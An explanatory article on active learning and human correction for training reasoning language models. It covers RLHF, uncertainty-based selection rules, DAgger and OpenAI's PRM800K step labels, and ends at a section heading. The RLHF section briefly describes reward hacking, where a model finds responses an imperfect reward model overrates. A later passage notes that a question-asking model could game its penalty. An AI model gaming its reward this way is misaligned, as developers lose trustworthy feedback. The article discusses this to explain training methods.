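# Active learning and human correction in training language models to reason

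## How people and a model take turns in training

In active learning, a machine-learning model helps choose which unlabelled examples get labels next during its training. Researchers have studied it since the early 1990s, for most of that time on small tasks such as sorting documents into categories. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, an example can be a whole argument, such as a worked equation, a medical explanation or a ten-page proof. People mark the argument right or wrong, or rewrite the part that fails, and developers train the model on the result before the next round.

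Human judgements take time, and some take far longer than others, so it makes sense to be selective about which to request. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment in training from people's choices, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. An average choice took three to five seconds. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about three quarters of an hour per proof.

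Checking research mathematics takes even more expert time. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which about thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 AI solutions, or roughly a day and a half of expert time per solution. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the correct proofs were so odd or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The referees also noticed that the systems spelled out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones, so a reader could not use the level of detail to judge which parts of the argument were reliable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that by the third round, in October 2026, the organizers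 had made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

Proofs written in a formal language need much less human checking, because a computer can check every line. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, a machine check certified it without journal refereeing. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) treats this as a turning point for peer review. But most reasoning that people want from a model is in ordinary prose, which a person, or a model trained to imitate one, still has to read.

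### How judgements become training

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good response, which the model learns to imitate. Models trained to reason write a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. People can inspect this working and label each step as well as the result, which is useful because a solution can reach the right number by a bad argument.

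Writing model responses by hand is slow. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that. Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model whose output is a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual formula links scores to choices: the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

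$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model generates responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, but penalizes the language model for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

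The reward model only estimates what people would prefer, so as training pushes towards higher scores, it finds responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. The trained model also starts to produce responses unlike any in the comparisons the reward model was trained on. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting such weaknesses. So besides reducing the number of labels needed, keeping people in the process provides labels for the responses the model currently produces.

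Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The check takes little effort to run and leaves little room for dispute, but it works only when a program can check the outcome, and a matching answer doesn't show that the steps leading to it were correct. A prose proof usually has no short answer to match, so developers need human graders or a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct and may report where it fails.

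### The labelling loop

Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of active learning with language models, divide the cycle into five steps. For a model that solves problems they look like this:

1. **Initialize.** Developers take a model that can already attempt the problems, a pool of problems without labels, and a budget that limits how many labels they can buy.
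2. **Query.** The model writes one or more attempts at each problem. A selection rule, the formula that ranks candidates for labelling, turns those attempts into a number, and the highest-ranked problems go forward.
3. **Annotate.** People label the chosen attempts, or correct them.
4. **Train.** Developers add the new labels to the old ones and update the model, or the reward model that scores it.
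5. **Repeat or stop.** The updated model makes fresh attempts and the rule ranks again, until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

The process returns from step 5 to step 2, so data is collected over repeated rounds rather than all at once. A problem that was difficult for the model in the first round may be easy by the third, in which case the rule will not select it.

Retraining after every label would be too slow, so developers select problems in batches. But the fifty highest-ranked problems may be near-copies of one another. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes selection rules that avoid this by adding a diversity condition, for instance by grouping similar examples and choosing from different groups. Annotators may also have to wait while the model retrains.

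People do two jobs in this loop. The first is to label what the model selected, for example by marking a proof wrong, preferring one answer to another, or approving a step. The second is to correct what the model wrote, which adds new text. Zhang and colleagues trace this second job to older language tasks, where annotators fixed the model's best guess instead of writing from scratch. Interactive machine translation went further, with the translator correcting the first wrong character and the system regenerating everything after it. The same approach suits a chain of thought, where one bad step often spoils all the later ones.

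A label can help train a reward model or serve directly as a reward, while a corrected solution can serve as an example for fine-tuning. Whether the process counts as active learning depends on whether a rule selects the work people see, which is separate from whether they label or correct it. People can correct attempts drawn at random, or they can simply mark answers right or wrong on problems that a rule has chosen.

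The phrase "weak to strong" has two senses in this area. It can describe a model that starts weak and improves over several rounds, which is measured by comparing its scores before and after. It can also describe a weak supervisor in charge of a strong model. A person or a smaller model labels work by a more capable one, and the question is whether the trained model ends up better than its supervisor. Researchers call that outcome weak-to-strong generalization. A single training loop can move from the first situation to the second, since a grader who easily corrects the first round's proofs may struggle to judge those from the tenth. But people can sometimes judge a task that they can't do well themselves. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although controlling its joints by hand would have been very difficult for a person.

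### Three selection rules

Most selection rules try to find the examples about which the model is least certain. For a problem with a short final answer, the simplest way is to let the model try many times and count. Suppose it makes $K$ attempts, and $n_a$ of them end in answer $a$. Vote agreement is the share that went to the most common answer:

$$\alpha = \frac{\max_a n_a}{K}.$$

A rule based on agreement sends the problems with the lowest $\alpha$ to people. Counting how often each answer occurs can also be used to choose the model's answer. This method, called self-consistency, takes the most common answer from several chains of thought. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 attempts. Voting helps when correct attempts reach the same answer and mistaken ones are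 spread over many different answers.

Entropy uses the whole spread of votes. With $p_a = n_a/K$ for the share of attempts that gave answer $a$,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a.$$

It is zero when every attempt agrees and grows as the votes spread out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The rule picks the problems with the highest $H$. Here are three problems with ten attempts each:

| Votes | Agreement | Entropy (nats) | Place in the queue |
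|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3–3 | 0.4 | 1.09 | first |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | second |
| 10–0, all ten wrong | 1.0 | 0 | last |

For the 9–1 problem the sum is $-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$. Agreement and entropy give the same order in this table, but the orders can differ. If one problem has votes of 6–4 and another has votes of 7–1–1–1, an agreement rule would choose the first, which has lower agreement (0.6 against 0.7). An entropy rule would choose the second, which has higher entropy (0.94 against 0.67) because its minority votes are for three different answers.

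A proof has no short answer to count. There, and wherever a reward model supplies the scores, developers can train several scorers and measure how far they differ. If $M$ scorers give an example the scores $s_1,\dots,s_M$, with mean $\bar s$, the variance across this ensemble is

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(s_m-\bar s)^2,$$

and the rule picks the examples with the largest $V$. Christiano and colleagues chose their video clips this way, training each scorer on a different random resample of the same human choices. When each scorer simply votes for one of two options and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first, the variance reduces to $p(1-p)$, a form that *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses. It peaks at 0.25 when the scorers split evenly.

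### Confident errors

The last row of the table shows the serious weakness of vote-based rules. All ten attempts are wrong, so a human label would be very useful, but the rule puts the problem at the bottom of the queue. No refinement of the formula helps, because ten identical wrong answers produce exactly the same counts as ten identical right answers. *TrAC* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, notes that a unanimous vote assigns both cases the same confidence. The damage can be worse if the developers also use the majority answer as a pseudo-label, a label the model supplies itself, because training would then reinforce the mistake.

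Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often such errors occur and how well existing methods find them. They counted an error as self-consistent when the model's default answer and 15 randomly sampled answers were all wrong and all had the same meaning. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. When an entropy-based detector was tested on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, it scored 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

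Chains of thought seem to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models of two sizes on five benchmarks, with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell by a factor of about 2.7, so a stronger reasoner may leave fewer errors to find, though those that remain are harder to expose by majority vote.

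A second model can help detect some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding evidence from another model's internal activity. Choosing some problems at random also helps, because a problem on which all the model's answers agree then has the same chance of reaching a person as any other.

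### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

A label may teach a model little even when the model is clearly unsure. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, but they cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise such as disagreement between graders over how much detail a proof must contain.

Suppose five scorers each estimate the probability that a grader would pass a given solution. For solution A, all five give 0.5. For solution B, they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 for both, so a rule that uses only the mean treats them as equally uncertain. The standard deviation (the square root of $V$) is 0 for A and about 0.28 for B. On the usual interpretation, the evidence so far has led the scorers to agree that A is a coin toss, while they have learned different things about B, and a label would show which of them to trust.

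Expected information gain measures this. It is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The average forecast is 0.5 for both solutions, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each individual forecast for A also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the gain is zero. The individual forecasts for B have an average entropy of 0.51 nats, so the gain is about 0.18 nats.

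The reading of A needs some caution, because five scorers that share a starting model and most of their data can also agree because they share a blind spot. In that case, a label would help. Low variance is decent evidence of aleatoric uncertainty only if the scorers had a real chance to differ. Answer votes have a related weakness, since a 4–3–3 split has the same entropy whether the model has not learned to solve the problem or the problem's wording allows three answers.

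### The random baseline and the simulated annotator

Almost any batch of good labels improves a model. If accuracy rises ten points after training on a thousand carefully selected labels, that doesn't show that the selection helped, because a thousand labels drawn at random might have done as much. The fair test is to compare the result with a random baseline, a model trained the same way on the same number of labeled examples chosen at random. Only the difference in accuracy between the two runs can be attributed to the selection rule.

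Selecting examples by uncertainty can work less well than selecting them at random. A random sample resembles the pool it comes from, whereas an uncertainty rule can fill a batch with outliers and badly posed questions. Christiano and colleagues called their own variance rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Counting labels can also make a rule that picks hard cases look more efficient than it is, because difficult and ambiguous examples may take annotators longer, as Zhang and colleagues note.

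A proper comparison therefore requires running the loop several times, with different selection rules and random draws, and paying for labels each time. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, call this unrealistic for academic research. Most experimenters instead simulate the annotator by hiding the labels in an already labeled dataset and revealing each one when the selection rule picks its example. Another model can also take the person's place.

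Simulating annotators makes experiments cheap and repeatable but less realistic. A stored answer arrives instantly and costs the same for every problem. Real people are slower on hard cases and sometimes make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person's choice was random. The bias from simulation can also work against the selection rule being tested. Margatina and Aletras suspect that simulation is one reason selection sometimes fails to beat random sampling, and that results on ready-made datasets may understate how well it could work on real ones. A model used in place of an annotator also makes errors. When Gonzalez and colleagues asked language models to grade the same proofs as their experts, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%.

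Evidence from real annotators working with large models was still scarce at the start of 2025. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 language-technology researchers and practitioners and found 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Most used small models, mainly text classifiers, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more.

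## People rewriting a model's reasoning

The most direct way for a person to improve a model's reasoning is to write some of it. Two studies used the model's uncertainty to select what people worked on. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, had a person write full solutions to the questions on which the model's answers varied most. Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, had people correct individual steps in solutions the model had written. Both studies relied mainly on GPT-3-era models that OpenAI has since retired. They changed the prompt or the output without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. More recent work uses corrections to change the weights.

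### Choosing which examples to write

A language model can pick up a way of reasoning from a few solved examples at the top of its prompt. Researchers used to write about eight of these, for questions they had drawn at random or made up. Active-Prompt, a method proposed by Diao and colleagues, uses the model's uncertainty to choose the questions. The model answered up to 1,000 training questions ten times each. The researchers ranked the questions either by entropy or by disagreement, the number of different answers divided by the number of attempts. One co-author then wrote out the reasoning for the top four to eight questions, and those solutions went into the prompt for every test question.

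The tests covered eight datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and letter puzzles. For the random baseline, the same annotator wrote solutions to the same number of randomly drawn questions. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, average accuracy was 79.4% for random questions, 80.9% for questions chosen by disagreement and 81.6% for those chosen by entropy. The weaker text-davinci-002 gained more, rising from 71.8% with random questions to 74.9% with disagreement and 75.3% with entropy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.2% with questions chosen by code-davinci-002's disagreement, so questions chosen using one model also helped another.

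Diao and colleagues also compared ways of measuring uncertainty. These are the accuracies with code-davinci-002, in percent:

| How the questions were chosen | GSM8K | ASDiv | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.6 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Disagreement | 82.2 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Entropy | 83.4 | 89.3 | 95.5 |
| Variance | 75.2 | 86.4 | 94.0 |

Variance here is the numerical spread of the answers, scaled by the numbers in the question. Choosing questions by variance did no better than random choice on any of the three datasets, and did clearly worse on GSM8K. One likely reason is that a single extreme answer can produce a large spread even when the other nine agree. The researchers also tried asking the model how confident it was, but dropped this after a pilot because the model was overconfident. Disagreement is less useful for ranking yes-or-no questions, because only two answers are possible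 and many questions tie for the highest disagreement.

Selecting which questions to use as examples brings modest gains, and with so few examples, how the solutions are written matters too. When Diao and colleagues replaced their own solutions to the chosen GSM8K questions with the dataset's, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0%. This 1.8-point gain was half as large as the gain from choosing questions by disagreement instead of at random.

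### Repairing one step

Cai and colleagues asked people to write less. In their Manual Correction System, text-davinci-002 produced five solutions to each problem. For the 40% of problems with the highest entropy, a person reviewed only the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, and could modify, delete or add a step, usually a sentence. In one example, the model had written 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 303, and the person changed the result to 383. In another, the model had subtracted nine sweets from a count of oranges, and the person deleted the sentence. The model then wrote a new final answer based on the corrected reasoning.

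The researchers also measured what happened when people checked every problem. Accuracy is in percent:

| Dataset | No correction | Top 40% checked | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.8 | 92.2 | 97.7 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 68.0 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Joining last letters | 49.2 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
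| Tracking coin flips | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

On GSM8K, checking the 40% of problems with the highest entropy gave about 70% of the improvement from checking them all. A random 40% would be expected to give about 40% of it, so selecting by entropy helped. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on most datasets levelled off once people had checked the top 20% to 40%. The letter puzzle was an exception, because the five solutions disagreed on 65% of its problems and checking 40% could not cover them all.

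Entropy also missed the confident errors described earlier. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, all five solutions had the same answer for 1,502 of 2,280 questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong.

The more serious limit, shown in the last column, is that GSM8K accuracy stayed below 64% even when people checked every problem. Most mistakes there were not confined to one step. People could not fix 478 of the 568 wrong solutions by editing a step, because the model had, for instance, misread the question, chosen the wrong formula, or gone wrong throughout. Local edits could repair 88% of the errors in the letter puzzle but none in the coin-flip task, so Cai and colleagues' claim that local edits fix most faulty reasoning holds in their counts only for some tasks.

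These accuracies also measure a person and a model working together on the test questions. If the model makes the same slip on the next problem, somebody has to fix it again. To avoid that, developers have to train the model on the corrections.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Human experts' solutions rarely contain the mistakes a learner makes, so a model trained only to imitate them isn't shown how to recover from those mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed this problem for robots and games and proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

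Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when it is in a situation the expert would have reached. After one error it may be in a situation it never saw in training, where it could go on making errors until the end. An error at the first step can spoil $T$ steps, an error at the second can spoil $T-1$, and so on. The expected damage therefore grows with the square of the length, and the extra cost compared with the expert can be as high as

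$$T^2\epsilon.$$

With a 1% error rate, that allows one extra mistake in a 10-step task and 25 in a 50-step task.

DAgger changes the situations in which the expert gives labels:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task itself, and the system records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would take there.
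4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, the learner retrains on the whole set, and the process returns to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor learner does not spend whole attempts in hopeless situations.

Under this scheme the extra cost is at most about

$$uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 1 and the error rate is again 1%, the 50-step task allows half an extra mistake instead of 25. But the advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

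Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human expert supplying the correct steering for each image. Ordinary imitation did not improve as the expert supplied more laps, because the laps were similar and none showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell off after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner that only imitated it got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of jumping from right beside one.

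For a chain of thought, the situation is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. A DAgger label would be the step a person would write after the model's own flawed working. The model's output determines which situations people label, so no formula has to rank them by uncertainty. Some labellers for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset likewise wrote their own next step. One lap of the kart track gave about 1,000 labelled images at five a second, or a little over three minutes of driving. Nobody can write steps of a proof that fast, so it is difficult to collect as many labels for reasoning.

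### Taking over partway through

Researchers have recently revived DAgger for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, though mostly with a stronger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs, which could take up to 80 turns. The student model started each task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the expert took over and finished it. They kept only the attempts whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part.

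On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% before this training. Training on 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised that to 39.0%, 4.6 points higher than training on about 2,000 full demonstrations alone. Takeovers that began after turn 6 helped slightly more than earlier ones (about 32.5% against 31%, in a smaller comparison). Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's lowered the final result from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to the score before training. This suggests that training on human corrections should keep the model's faulty steps as context but not train the model to reproduce them.

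*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. The student and teacher alternated at random within a task, with the teacher acting less often as training went on, but the teacher supplied its preferred action at every turn regardless of who was acting. On SWE-bench Verified, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best competing training method, in which the student acted alone and learned to match the teacher's word probabilities. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the gains were only one and three tasks. Labelling every turn is practical when the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter model, but with a person it would bring back the labelling burden that makes DAgger hard to use for reasoning.

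Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, used real people and reduced that burden by letting them decide when to step in. Their system, Apollo, collects training data from agents doing machine-learning research, on runs that can last more than 30 hours. Annotators check on the agent from time to time and write to it only if it is drifting off course. The system adds their message to the text the agent reads once the agent has finished its current action. The researchers encouraged annotators to give advice that would carry over to other tasks, such as reading a software package's instructions to find the right data format, rather than supply a finished script. Before training, the system masks unreliable actions so that the model does not learn from them.

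Fu and colleagues trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, on these runs and tested it on InnovatorBench, a benchmark of research tasks. It scored more than 50% higher than the model before this training and 28% higher than a version trained without human interaction. The 28% is the better measure of what people contributed, since both versions had training. Neither comparison tests whether the annotators picked good moments to step in. They had no rule for choosing when to intervene, so they had to notice for themselves when a run had gone wrong.

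### What one edit can teach

Annotators can also correct an agent's reasoning. For *Mobile-R1* (2025), which trained an agent to operate a phone, they rewrote any wrong or redundant reasoning the model had written before an action. They then checked the resulting command against the screenshot and corrected it if necessary.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit like this provides three kinds of training signal. The edited text can serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, with the edited one preferred. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing, measured as the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other.

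The three signals fail in different ways. If a person fixes only the worst part of a response, the edited version is a poor target to imitate, but the preference is still valid because the edit improved on the original. Misra and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each signal and another on a mixture of two. During use, an algorithm tried all the models and gradually favoured the one whose responses needed the least editing. This worked better than relying on any one signal, although the users were simulated and the task was to learn their preferences.

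The cost signal would be harder to use for reasoning. Correcting 303 to 383 changes one character and makes a wrong answer right, while rewording a sound explanation may change hundreds. A cost based on the amount of editing would treat the wrong answer as the smaller fault. Using the corrected text as a training target, or pairing it with the original as a preference, avoids this problem.

### When people cannot write the correction

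All these methods assume that somebody knows what the model should have done. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) looks at users who do not. Its example is someone who wants a website but knows too little about software to write a full specification or reliably check one.

Their method, Scalable Interactive Oversight, divides the specification into a tree of small topics. For each topic, a model asks questions that the user can answer by picking or ranking options, or by replying "don't care" or "don't know". The system revises the remaining topics to fit the accumulated answers. A strong model then writes the specification. Zhou and colleagues scored it by the share of a hidden target document's requirements that it met. They had based the target document on a real website.

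In 37 test cases with simulated users, the score with GPT-5 was 0.670, compared with 0.503 for an ordinary conversation and 0.481 for a coding tool that asked no questions. The largest reported gain is 54%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554. But Gemini scored higher than 0.359 when it asked no questions (0.464), and the gain over that score is about 19%.

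There is less evidence from people. One real non-expert worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as they answered more questions. When a model built websites from the specifications, the improvement over the no-questions baseline was 0.319 according to a model judge and 0.067 according to human judges, who scored only the sites that ran.

Zhou and colleagues also used the feedback for training. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to ask questions, penalizing it by the share of its questions that drew a "don't care" from a simulated user. The average score rose by less than 0.01, from about 0.53, and it fell on two of the three parts of the specification that they had left out of training. Adding a reward from a judge model that could see the target document raised the average to 0.559. Zhou and colleagues call the result from user feedback alone a weak-to-strong effect, but it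 is very small. A questioner can also avoid "don't care" by asking about things users have opinions on, whether or not the answers improve the specification.

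## Human labels on each step: OpenAI's PRM800K

Marking a reasoning step right or wrong takes less work than rewriting it, so people can cover more steps in the same time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions from a version of GPT-4. A reward model helped choose most of the solutions the labellers saw. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K, which researchers were still using for comparison in 2026. The experiment itself is dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the test problems, which were hard for models in 2023, no longer are.

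### Outcome and process supervision

Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) gave the toy example of a solution to $x^2=4$ that contained wrong steps but ended with the right answer. Outcome supervision labels the whole solution correct, while process supervision labels the wrong steps incorrect.

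The test problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems with known answers. A program could therefore label outcomes automatically, but people had to label the steps. Their labels located the mistake in a failed solution, which an outcome reward model (ORM) has to infer because it learns only from results. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information.

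In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had compared the two methods on grade-school problems and found similar error rates in the final answers, although process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They kept the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, fixed and used the labels only to train the process reward model (PRM). They tested the PRM by having it pick the best of many attempts, so any improvement came from better judging.

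### What people marked

Labellers saw a problem, its final answer and the model's solution, one step per line. They did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. A positive step was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step met the same standard but made no progress. In practice, labellers could also use "neutral" for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading or a poor idea. They labelled all other steps negative.

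For most of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step. If a twelve-step solution first went wrong at step seven, the labeller marked the first seven steps and skipped the rest. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods provide the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the position of the first mistake in a wrong one. It also kept the labelling effort similar for tasks without an answer key, where a person has to look for a first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

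The PRM learned to predict the label after each step. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were correct:

$$S=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability for step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose the PRM gives the four steps of one solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. The product is 0.93. If the steps of another solution get 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is 0.28, because a single doubtful step pulls down the whole score.

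The product also slightly favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, but twenty such steps give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead would avoid this, but it made little difference to the test result (77.6%, against 78.2% for the product). Both figures count neutral steps as correct.

### Two phases of collection

In phase 1, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every alternative was negative, labellers could write their own step. Many alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. In others, the model kept producing negative steps that needed constant human attention. Phase 1 supplied only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

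For phase 2, the generator wrote complete solutions in advance, and Lightman and colleagues collected labels over ten rounds. In each round, the generator made many attempts at every problem, and a program discarded those with the right final answer. The current PRM ranked the rest, and people labelled the highest-scoring ones. The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the latest data before the next round.

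The labellers needed to understand the mathematics, and Lightman said in the talk that the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students, who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's at slightly better pay. Before phase 2, every labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each later round included 10 to 20 hidden test problems, and the researchers removed people whose performance fell too far.

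People produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding quality-control questions and steps that labellers could not complete, there were about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution.

Because of the selection rule, only 13.2% of solutions in phase 2 ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1. Across both phases, 14.2% of solutions ended correctly, but 73.1% of individual steps were correct, because even a failed solution usually begins with some correct steps.

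### Why choose convincing wrong answers?

Lightman and colleagues called the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. A solution is convincing if the current PRM gives it a high score, and its answer is wrong if it doesn't match the answer key. The score is the product of the PRM's probabilities that each step is correct, so a high score requires a high probability for nearly every step. But if the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. The PRM has therefore scored at least one step incorrectly, and a person can label that step correctly.

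One of the finished PRM's mistakes illustrates this. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? The model correctly counted 30 ways for the two moves to happen, but it counted only five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour, and answered 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she moved, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed the error. Labelling this solution would teach the PRM more than labelling one with an obvious slip that it already scored near zero.

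Unlike the uncertainty rules described earlier, this rule targets errors that the PRM is confident about. It can find them because it uses the correct answer, which comes from outside the model.

The rule's reliance on an answer key is also its main limitation. Without one, it can't be used to separate correct solutions from convincing mistakes among those that score highest. People can still label the steps of a proof, which Lightman considered an advantage of process supervision, but choosing which proofs to show them requires a different rule. Even with an answer key, the rule leaves out solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels would correct the answer check in those cases, but few such solutions reached the labellers.

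### Results with human labels

Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into their training data, so they tested on the remaining 500, with up to 1,860 generated solutions to each. They also tested on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly. Lightman reported the two lower MATH figures in the talk.

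| How the answer was chosen | MATH subset | Newer exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| Highest ORM score | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Highest PRM score | 78.2 | 72.9 |

The PRM's lead on MATH grew as there were more attempts to choose from. The generator solved one trigonometry problem about once in a thousand tries, but the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate with more attempts, because a larger sample was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM overrated.

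These figures compare the best PRM and the best ORM the team could build, which were trained on different data. PRM800K consists mostly of wrong solutions, so it was a poor training set for an ORM. Lightman and colleagues instead trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large. They also didn't collect human labels on randomly selected solutions for comparison, so we can't tell from the 78.2% how much the selection rule helped. Lightman explained that the team could afford to run the full collection only once.

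### The 2.6-fold gain came from a simulation

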